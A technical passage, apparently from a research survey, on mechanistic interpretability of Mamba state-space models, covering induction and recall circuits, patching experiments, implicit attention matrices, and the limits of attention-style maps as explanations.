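In associative recall the value always comes directly after its key, so a fixed shift is enough to pair them. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance varies. A random grammar generates a string of nested phrases, each ending in a head token that is the parent of the phrase's other parts. The model reads the string, followed by one of its tokens, and has to name that token's parent. This is closer to working out who ate the chicken in a sentence, where the number of words between the eater and the food can vary.

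Mamba matched or beat every other architecture on Treecall at every size. With its convolution, it again retrieved the answer in one layer. Without the convolution, the largest model still scored 93.4 per cent, slightly more than Based, but it used a different mechanism. Restoring the value's position now recovered most of the lost performance, so the first layer had carried the key to the value's position and the second had looked it up there, as in a transformer's two-layer induction.

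The result shows that Mamba's recurrence can perform the function of a previous-token head, at least on this task. It also makes the failure on associative recall harder to explain, since the same two-layer mechanism should in principle have been available there. The experiments don't establish whether the model could not use this mechanism for that task or just didn't learn it.

Treecall scores may partly reflect guessing, because the grammar makes some pairings more likely than others. Arora and colleagues checked this by keeping a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs out of training. The largest attention model correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions about familiar pairs and 68 per cent of those about new ones. Mamba also generalised to new pairs, but less well than attention.

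### Pretrained Mamba writes a token one position late

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, looked for induction in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, which has 24 layers and learned from ordinary text. They gave it random sequences of the form A B … A and used path patching, a version of activation patching in which a change can reach the output only along chosen routes. They narrowed the mechanism down in three steps, each time measuring the change in B's score (its logit):

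1. **Which layer's state holds B.** They replaced one layer's state just before the second A with the state from a text containing a different B. In layer 17, counting from 0, this lowered the score by 8 to 10 points at every distance they tried, from 8 to 128 tokens.
2. **Where B enters that state.** They patched the convolution's output in layer 17 at each position. The token *after* B accounted for a drop of 9 to 17 points. Patching at B itself changed almost nothing.
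3. **What the convolution combines.** They patched the convolution's input. Changing B at B's position cost 9 to 15 points, and changing A at A's position cost 8 to 11.

Wang and colleagues call the result an off-by-one pattern. At the token after B, the convolution combines B from one step back with A from two steps back, and the layer stores them together. When A appears again, the layer retrieves B.

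Changing A lowers B's score by 8 to 11 points, which shows that the score depends on what came before B. If the model raised B's score only because B had occurred earlier, changing B would lower it but changing A would not.

When the text contained a different A, patching the convolution's input at B's position changed the score by at most 1.5 points. The effect should have been large if an earlier layer had copied A into B's position, as a previous-token head does. Layer 17 therefore seems to pair the tokens itself, much like the one-layer construction of Koren and colleagues but one token later.

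Other layers contribute less. Wang and colleagues mention a weaker effect in layer 20, which fell from 2.0 points at 8 tokens to 0.7 at 128. They describe most other layers as irrelevant, but at 64 and 128 tokens layer 12 had an effect of about 2 points, larger than layer 20's. The circuit may therefore involve more layers at long distances.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same delay in layer 39 of the 370-million-parameter Mamba, using a task in which the model must name the friend who receives an object. To find out how names enter that layer's state, they separately patched the convolution's contributions from the current token and from each earlier one. The previous token's contribution was the important one, at the position just after each name.

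They could also replace the name stored there. They averaged the recurrence's input at that position over 50 to 100 texts for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model then favoured the new name more than 95 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that the position after a name holds the name's identity in a form that later steps use.

This task is weaker evidence for induction because the sentence ends in a word such as "to", which doesn't repeat a key, and the right answer is the friend mentioned only once. The stored vectors also differed between a name's first and second mention. The convolution in layer 39 doesn't reach far enough back to distinguish the two mentions, so some earlier layer must already have marked the repeated names. The task relies on the same delayed writing as induction but needs more than a single match.

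Nobody has explained the delay, and both groups leave it as an open question. Wang and colleagues point out that the model could in theory write B into the state immediately.

### Where an induction entry should appear

These findings imply that in the repeated-block test, the large entry in row i of the implicit attention matrix α should be at i−T+2 instead of i−T+1, because the pair enters the state one token late. In the block matrix, the weight should be at i−T+1 in the channels that carry B's value and at i−T in the channels that carry A's identity for the key.

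| Model and task | Reading position | Expected column in α | Layer, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130M, random pairs (Wang and colleagues) | Second A | Token after B | 17 of 24 |
| Small Mamba, associative recall (Arora and colleagues) | Query | Token after the value | Mostly 0 |
| Small Mamba without convolution, Treecall (Arora and colleagues) | Query | The value | 1 |
| Mamba, 370M, naming a friend (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso) | Last token | Token after the name | 39 of 48 |
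| Falcon-Mamba-7B, multiple choice (Bick and colleagues) | Answer position | End of an answer option | 36 of 64 |

These columns are predictions based on patching results, since none of the studies measured an induction score in α. The first row is the best place to test them because the layer, task and position are known.

The filter limits how far the target can shift. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that in the 370-million-parameter model, the filter's weight for the token three steps back was always zero, probably because of a bug in the training code. That model's convolution therefore covers only three tokens, which is just enough to pair A and B at the token after B. A search in that model can use a narrower band than the usual four positions.

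### Retrieval through summaries

The last row of the table covers the gather-and-aggregate mechanism, which retrieves an answer through summaries of the options. Bick and colleagues tested it by editing the token-to-token maps. They cut each model down to the layers needed for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and kept only the suspected heads in the last two of these layers. They then blocked every entry that the mechanism doesn't need, so gather heads could read only within an answer option and aggregate heads could read only the ends of options.

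They report that accuracy survived this masking in the transformer and in both SSMs. In Falcon-Mamba, four aggregate channels restored only about 86 per cent of the score, compared with 95 per cent for two heads in Llamba, a Mamba-2 model, and 98 per cent for a single attention head in Llama. This is direct evidence that a few channels of a pretrained Mamba can do most of the retrieval for a task, and that this retrieval depends on the entries identified in the theory.

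Results from the full models are less clear. Bick and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on a synthetic lookup task and removed the top 30. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68 to 39 per cent in Llama but only from 61 to 58 per cent in Llamba. They attribute the small drop to redundancy, with many heads each contributing a little. The ranking may also have missed the heads that Llamba uses for multiple-choice questions. But Llamba's perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, rose by 82 per cent, so the removed heads did matter for some kinds of recall.

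A gather head doesn't match a repeated token, so the mechanism isn't induction in the sense of the A B … A test. Bick and colleagues leave open the mechanism's role in copying and in-context learning.

### Changing the matrix before training

In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) changed the implicit attention matrix at the start of training, rather than patching a trained model, and observed whether the model learned to copy.

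They had noticed that Mamba models that fail to copy look only at the recent past. When they replaced one layer of an eight-layer Mamba with attention, the model copied perfectly, and that layer's map showed a stripe running back to the original string. They then chose starting weights that make a Mamba layer behave similarly. Setting the decay and Δ close to 1 reduces the matrix to

α(i,j) ≈ Cᵢ · Bⱼ

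Making the linear maps that produce C and B similar to each other gives any pair of positions with similar vectors a large weight. Another option is to set the short convolution to pass each token through unchanged.

With this initialisation, a four-layer Mamba learned within a few hundred steps to copy strings twice as long as those in training with reasonable accuracy, whereas earlier work had needed tens of thousands of steps. The layer's final map resembled the attention layer's. A Mamba-2 model with a state size of 32 and this initialisation copied about as well as one with a state size of 512 and the default initialisation. At least part of Mamba's poor copying therefore comes from training, although the capacity limit of Jelassi and colleagues still applies.

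Trockman and colleagues tried all sixteen combinations of the four changes. In Mamba-1, only the slow decay had a clear effect, and making C and B similar added very little. This result shows that copying in Mamba-1 requires a long memory, but it gives little evidence on whether an attention-like match at the start of training helps. In Mamba-2, the slow decay and the similarity between C and B each helped. Adding the unchanged convolution helped further, and many runs reached 100 per cent.

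Trockman and colleagues found it helpful to start with a convolution that leaves tokens unchanged, while Arora and colleagues' models needed the convolution to mix neighbouring tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict, because training can change the filter and the tasks differ. Trockman and colleagues assume that earlier layers add a position code to each token, so the layer can find the right place in the string by position, without pairing each token with the one before it. A model that copies this way would show a clean stripe without performing induction.

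They also looked for similar layers in a pretrained Mamba with 48 layers, apparently the 370-million-parameter model. They initialized every layer of a smaller model with the weights of a single pretrained layer, then trained the smaller model to copy. Layer 31 was an especially good starting point and had slow decays and similar maps for C and B. In the 370-million-parameter model, however, naming the right friend depends on layer 39. The two tasks may use different layers, or how well a layer's weights work as a starting point for copying may be a poor guide to what the layer does in its original model.

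### Distilled models and hybrids

Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention to Mamba*, took the idea of starting from attention further by converting a trained transformer, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They first trained a linear attention layer to imitate each of its softmax attention layers. They then used the resulting keys and queries as B and C in a modified Mamba-2, with a decay of 1 and a convolution and gate that initially did nothing. Finally, they continued training the whole model. The figures here come from a corrected version, which replaces results affected by a bug in the training of the decay.

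The converted model almost matched its teacher in perplexity (14.01 against 13.86), but on LAMBADA it predicted the last word correctly 32.7 per cent of the time, against 42.1 per cent for the teacher. Moudgil and colleagues attribute the gap to weak recall in linear attention, because the missing word appears earlier in about 80 per cent of the passages. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't score those passages separately, and the converted model also scored about five points below the teacher on two other tests, BoolQ and HellaSwag.

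Perplexity is also a poor guide to recall here because the student had just trained on the kind of web text used to measure perplexity. At 160 million parameters, the student had much better perplexity than its teacher (24.2 against 39.4) but a lower LAMBADA score (16.0 against 22.4 per cent).

Adding the convolution to the converted model didn't change its perplexity and had no clear effect on its LAMBADA performance. This fits a transformer-like mechanism. The teacher's earlier layers may already have put the previous token's identity into the keys, so the convolution wouldn't need to pair adjacent tokens. Confirming this would require patching, which Moudgil and colleagues didn't do.

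Experiments on hybrids show more clearly where retrieval happens. In Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, Bick and colleagues selected nine attention heads that mattered for multiple choice. They set the last row of each head's attention matrix to zero, so the heads could no longer move information to the position where the model answers. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent (chance is 25 per cent), so the intact Mamba layers could not make up for the loss. Scores on tests of factual knowledge hardly changed.

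A swap in the opposite direction supports this. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama. The assembled model scored 33 per cent on MMLU. Replacing a single layer with the Llama original usually had little effect or lowered the score, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50 per cent. Using only one head from that layer raised it to 44 per cent.

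The Mamba layers of a hybrid still affect what the model can recall. Jiang and colleagues ran their video model once on all tokens and once with only the highest-ranked tokens present from the start. At about 40 per cent of the model's depth, the vectors of the kept tokens differed by 45 degrees between the runs, compared with 22 degrees in a transformer. They conclude that kept tokens absorb information from the others through the recurrent state. Removing tokens also changes the decays and the neighbours that the convolution mixes, which could explain some of the difference. If their conclusion is right, blocking attention to a token in a late layer doesn't hide it from a hybrid, because later tokens may already carry part of its content.

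### Induction by another route, or something else?

There is good evidence of induction on random pairs in the 130-million-parameter Mamba. The prediction depends on both A and B, the layer stores them together, and the effect holds at distances from 8 to 128 tokens, which rules out a channel that reads from a fixed distance. Unlike in a transformer, a convolution replaces the previous-token head, one layer does what would take a transformer two, and the pair enters the state one token late. These differences don't matter if induction means finding what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If it means a circuit of two heads in different layers, researchers have found it in Mamba only on Treecall, after removing the convolution.

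Wang and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of model represent. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into simpler features, to find each Pythia feature's closest match in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. This makes a shared algorithm more plausible, but two models can represent the same things and still move information between tokens differently.

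The other reading, that Mamba produces the same behaviour through a different mechanism, is stronger outside this test. Copying by position and retrieval through summaries can both produce correct answers from context without matching a repeated token. Falcon-Mamba, the largest pure SSM here that didn't learn from a transformer, provides evidence for retrieval through summaries. No one has traced the A B … A circuit in a Mamba of that size.

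Even in the small model, the evidence is mostly about storage. The patches show what enters the state and where, but the match between the second A and the stored key is inferred from the outputs. One could test it by replacing only C at the last position with the C from a text that ends in a different key, which would leave every pair in the state. If the model then gave the other key's value, that would show that the match between C and the stored keys selects the answer.

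## Where the scores mislead

The induction circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in the 130-million-parameter Mamba should put its large weight on the token after B. Anyone looking for a stripe at B itself would miss the circuit, even though the matrix would be correct. In most of the failures below, the scores are likewise correct but easy to misinterpret.

### A zero score does not mean no influence

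Every weight in α depends on more of the text than the two tokens it connects. For example, in the text A B C R A, with keys and queries as in the earlier examples, suppose the decay is 0.9 at every token except R, which cuts the state to 0.01 of its value. The query at the last A matches only the key at B, and the decays at C, R and the last A reduce the weight on B to 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0081. R's own weight is 0 because its key encodes C, which the query does not match.

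If R decayed like any other token, the weight on B would be 0.9³ = 0.729, ninety times as large.

| | Weight on B | Weight on R | B's share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| R cuts the state to 0.01 | 0.0081 | 0 | 100% |
| R decays like the other tokens | 0.729 | 0 | 100% |

R determines whether the layer can still retrieve B, but R's score is zero in both cases. The zero is correct in that none of R's value reaches the output, and knocking out R's entry would change nothing. The induction score in the last column is a bigger problem for a search, because it is perfect in both cases. Dividing by the row's total hides the loss.

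In the full matrix, a reset like this appears as a faint block where all the columns to the left of R fade at once, from R's row downwards. In a single row, it appears as a total weight far below that of the same row in a control text.

One can give R credit by calculating how the output would change if R had an ordinary decay a₀. In a Mamba-2 head, every weight that spans token k contains the factor aₖ exactly once, so the change at position i is

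E(i,k) = (a₀/aₖ − 1) Σⱼ α(i,j) xⱼ, for j < k

For R this gives (90 − 1) × 0.0081x₂ = 0.72x₂. In Mamba-1 the decay differs between state coordinates, so each of the N terms needs its own correction. The formula needs no second run of the model, but it changes only the decay, whereas in a real layer a smaller Δ at R would also make R write less to the state. The choice of a₀ is also a convention, and the channel's median decay is a reasonable value.

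Tokens like R are common in ordinary text. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1, Jiang and Zhang found that 29 per cent of channels raise Δ specifically at the start of the text, and another 30 per cent do so at two kinds of boundary token, such as the start and line breaks. Raising Δ at a line break can erase what the channel has stored from earlier text, whereas at the start there is nothing to erase. The repeated-block test contains no line breaks, so a channel could pass it and still lose most of its state at the end of every line of real text. Adding line breaks between or within the blocks would reveal this.

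A fuller remedy is to explain the scores themselves. For transformers, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) breaks attention patterns down into interactions between features, which are interpretable components of a model's internal vectors. Mamba's product of C and B has the same form as a transformer's product of query and key, so a similar breakdown should be possible, but it would also have to explain the decay at every token between the source token and the current one.

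### A map between positions is not a map between words

At the input to the first layer, position j holds only token j. Every layer then adds information from other positions, so a large weight on position j in a deep layer may have little to do with token j.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case in Claude Haiku 3.5, a transformer. HeadVis is Anthropic's interactive tool for inspecting attention heads. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, a connection that the words themselves don't suggest. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a", which the later head then read. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

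Weights on words with no apparent relevance, such as articles and punctuation, are a reason to check earlier layers. Luger and colleagues found the source by ranking all heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", then checking what the top head wrote. In Mamba, one can do the same with contribution vectors, then patch the vector at position j to test whether the later layer depends on what an earlier layer put there.

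Rollout is an attempt to solve the problem for all layers at once by multiplying their matrices. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, explicitly assuming that layers combine the identities of the input tokens linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. They tested it on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word marker, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated these changes with the attention scores.

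| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw attention was informative in the first layer and almost useless in the next few, while rollout improved with depth. But rollout's success didn't carry over to DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Its correlation with input gradients never exceeded 0.13 in that model, hardly better than raw attention's.

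The assumption can fail because a weight sets how much of each vector a layer mixes in, but doesn't determine which parts of the vector survive. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that rollout in a transformer omits the value and output projections, normalisation and the feed-forward layers. A projection can discard the part of a vector that came from token k, and rollout would still pass k's full share to the layers above. For Mamba, rollout on α also omits the convolution and the gate.

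Biccari and colleagues also describe a failure that comes from the multiplication itself. They measure how much the rows of a rollout matrix differ by

κ = ½ max Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

where the maximum is over all pairs of rows i and k. If κ is small, all rows are close to one common profile, so the matrix no longer shows which output position drew on which token. In their transformers, trained to predict age from blood measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. They stress that this alone is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

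In a causal language model, the only profile that all positions can share puts all the weight on the first token, because the first position can attend only to itself. Suppose every layer of a transformer divides its attention evenly over the tokens so far, and rollout gives equal weight to this attention and the residual stream. At position 2, each layer then keeps 75 per cent of the weight on token 2 and moves the rest to token 1. After 12 layers, token 1 has 97 per cent of the weight at position 2, although no layer's attention favoured it. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

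The theorem of Biccari and colleagues requires each row's entries to be positive and sum to 1, so it doesn't apply to Mamba's matrices as they stand. The bias can still occur because Mamba is also causal. Rollout maps are probably of little use if they look the same for two unrelated output positions. For induction, it is safer to use single-layer maps and connect them by patching.

### Attention as explanation, without a softmax

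Before Mamba existed, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with one attention layer to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

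Neither expectation held consistently. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and 0.08 to 0.13 on newsgroup posts. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the recurrent network had mixed the words before the attention layer weighted them, so the weight on a position again might not reflect only the word at that position.

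The second test was to shuffle the attention weights, or to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction. The search found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words probably determine the prediction.

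Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with the rest of the network, so alternative weights chosen separately for each text don't come from any model. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. On some of the tasks, attention hardly mattered. Fixing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score on news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960.

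Wiegreffe and Pinter then built a fairer test by training a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This worked for film reviews, among other tasks, with no loss of accuracy. But a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation reached an F1 score of 0.700 with the new weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal ones. They concluded that attention weights contain real information about the words, but that nobody should treat them as the only faithful account of a prediction.

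Mamba has no softmax, which affects these arguments differently:

- **Agreement with other measures.** This test doesn't involve the softmax and carries over in full. So does the suspected cause of disagreement, since the short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens even in the first layer.
- **Alternative weights for one text.** Without a softmax, such weights are too easy to find for their existence to mean much. If two tokens have the values 1 and 2, a softmax can produce an output of 2 only by putting all its weight on the second. A Mamba channel can also produce it with a weight of 2 on the first. In a Mamba-2 head with 64 channels, any text of more than 64 tokens allows other weights that give exactly the same output at a given position.
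- **Weights as part of a model.** Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is stronger for Mamba, because the entries of α depend on one another. A decay affects every weight that spans its token, and the limited state restricts the rank of the matrix. Most matrices that someone might substitute therefore don't correspond to any values of Δ, B and C.
- **A second model.** One could train another Mamba to give the same predictions with a different α. This would be a better test than substituting weights, and it works with or without a softmax.

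Softmax makes a transformer head's attention weights sum to one, so a large weight on the first token may just be left over, even if the token matters little. Mamba has no softmax, and Jiang and Zhang point out that its state sink can't be explained this way, because nothing forces Δ to be large at one token when it is small at others.

### What an exact matrix leaves open

Defenders of α can reply that it describes one linear step exactly, and the mathematics behind this is sound. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) proves a precise correspondence between diagonal state-space models and masked linear attention, in which the two produce the same complete output.

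But exactness didn't settle the earlier dispute over whether attention weights explain a transformer's predictions. Those weights also give the exact proportions in which a head combines its value vectors, and Jain and Wallace didn't deny this when they questioned the weights as explanations.

In Mamba, α is exact only for a single layer's recurrence on one text, with Δ, B and C fixed. It doesn't show how the text produced those values, what the inputs contain or whether later layers use the output.

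It also assumes that the state starts at zero. If one saves a state h₀ partway through a long text and analyses only what follows, the output has an additional term,

Cᵢ (Āᵢ ⋯ Ā₁) h₀

which doesn't belong to any token in the analysed part. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* accounts for this term by giving the attention layer a matching initial memory. In a search for induction, leaving it out could hide the first occurrence of the repeated pair entirely, so the analysed text should include both occurrences.

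### A pattern without a function

A map can look the same whether or not the model uses the information. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model sometimes used a word that its instructions forbade. On the prompts that pushed most strongly towards the forbidden word, the model gave the words "Do not" 0.6 per cent of its attention both when it obeyed and when it failed. The forbidden word in the instruction got 1.2 per cent when it obeyed and 1.1 per cent when it failed. These figures are averages over heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few heads, but the averages themselves do not predict the outcome.

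Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, studied the gap between pattern and function by trying to strengthen induction during training. They trained transformers with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and for some models they added snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. Some models were trained on snippets that repeated the tokens in the same order, some on snippets that reversed them, and some on both kinds. Snippets preceded half of the natural texts at first, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

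In the two smaller models, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier and in slightly larger numbers. Few-shot results on 14 standard benchmarks stayed about the same. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the snippets made little difference in the smaller models, and the largest model did better without them. The snippets also made models of every size worse at predicting ordinary text. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 14.1 to 14.9. Part of this decline may have occurred because the snippets displaced natural text.

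Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores, one per layer at these model sizes, and compared the damage with the effect of removing random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the simpler tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Repeated snippets: induction heads removed | Repeated snippets: random heads removed |
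|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that models trained only on natural text depend more on their induction heads, while the snippets produce redundant ones. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. Subtracting the effect of removing random heads reverses the order at 0.5 billion parameters, where the damage becomes 10.4 points for natural text and 14.1 for snippets. In the smallest model, removing random heads improved accuracy by 17 per cent, so the noise is about as large as the effects. The snippets also didn't strengthen the pattern at a billion parameters, where 6 heads had positive induction scores, compared with 12 in the model trained on natural text.

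It is safer to conclude that training can raise induction scores without making a model better at learning from its context. The evidence comes from transformers, but Jiang and Zhang found a related result in Mamba-2. In some heads, Δ responded to both the start of the text and line breaks, much as it did in other heads, but silencing the two groups had different effects.

### Narrow tests and ordinary text

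Even a head that a test identifies correctly may mostly do something else. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had identified as counting the characters in a line. On ordinary text, it connected the parts of words that the tokeniser had split, and the parts of years such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seemed to repeat relevant content from the context more generally.

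An induction score based on identical tokens can also miss heads that perform what Luger and colleagues call fuzzy induction, in which the two occurrences of A only need to be similar. One head matched "gleam" with "dream" by sound, then attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied it. Others matched translations or antonyms. Literal copying was more common in early layers and fuzzy matching in later ones, so the repeated-block test may be least reliable in the later layers.

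All of this evidence comes from attention heads in transformers. Mamba-1's channels may be harder to interpret in this respect. Luger and colleagues observe that a head can write unrelated behaviours in different directions, which later layers can tell apart, whereas a single neuron writes along one direction. A Mamba-1 channel also writes along one direction, so if it has several behaviours, later layers need other channels to tell which one is active. A candidate from the repeated-block test should therefore also be run on a large sample of ordinary text, to check how many of the passages with the largest contributions contain a repeated token.

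### Recall without a clear stripe

Conversely, a layer can perform recall even when its map shows no stripe. Pitorro and Treviso's small copying models reproduced strings even though their α maps recovered the expected diagonal poorly. Inaccurate scores may explain part of this, but compression can blur the stripe even when the map is exact and recall is nearly perfect.

In the compressed version of Koren and colleagues' recall circuit, keys have only N coordinates, so the keys of different tokens can't all be orthogonal. With N = 16, two random keys of length 1 overlap by about 0.2 on average, ignoring the sign. Suppose a text contains 50 key–value pairs followed by a query, and nothing decays. The correct position has a weight of 1 and the other 99 stored keys have a combined weight of about 20, so the correct position gets only about 5 per cent of the row's total weight.

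The output can still be right, because the value vectors have many more coordinates than the keys, and the wrong values mostly point in unrelated directions. Koren and colleagues derive an approximate probability of correct recall for their simplified linear layer,

p ≈ Φ(x − √(2 ln V)), with x = √(ND / (aF + N))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, V the size of the vocabulary, D the width of the embedding, F the number of facts and a a constant. With N = 16, D = 1,024, F = 50 and V = 50,000, the square root of 2 ln V is about 4.7. Even if a is as large as 4, x is 8.7 and the predicted recall is over 99.9 per cent. A layer could therefore answer almost every question correctly with an induction score of 0.05, far below the 0.3 that researchers use for transformers. The formula matched trained linear models well, but for the full Mamba it needed an adjusted constant.

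Averaging over many texts helps here, provided one averages the signed weights before taking absolute values. In this example the match always has weight 1, while the accidental overlaps vary in sign and tend to cancel. Averaging over 100 random texts raises the correct position's share from 5 per cent to about a third, and averaging over 400 raises it to about half. Taking absolute values first would leave the share at 5 per cent however many texts one used.

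Researchers can also read the state of a small model directly. Koren and colleagues found that the raw state of a trained layer looked meaningless. But when they multiplied it on one side by the maps that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the maps that turn outputs into tokens, they got a table of keys and values that closely matched the facts in the text. The method is simple because their model has one layer and no activation or gate.

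A model may also spread recall over several channels, so that none has a clear stripe. For example, one channel could have a weight of 0.5 on both the right token and a wrong one, while a second channel has 0.5 on the right token and −0.5 on the wrong one. If each token has the same value in both channels and the output projection adds the channels, the wrong token's contributions cancel. Each channel has an induction score of only 0.5, but together they retrieve the right token perfectly. Contribution vectors handle this case correctly.

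The convolution can hide recall in a different way. In the text A B A, the usual four-token filter mixes B into the recurrence's input at the second A. B's contribution therefore appears on the diagonal of α, as if it came from the current token. The block matrix assigns the weight to B, but the layer has not matched a query to a key.

Using blocks much longer than the filter rules out this case, at least within one layer. If the second copy of a block is much easier to predict than a shuffled one but no channel passes the search, the model is recalling something that the individual maps don't show. The next step is to cut off whole layers' access to the first block, find the layers where this makes the prediction worse, and examine those layers' channels as a group.
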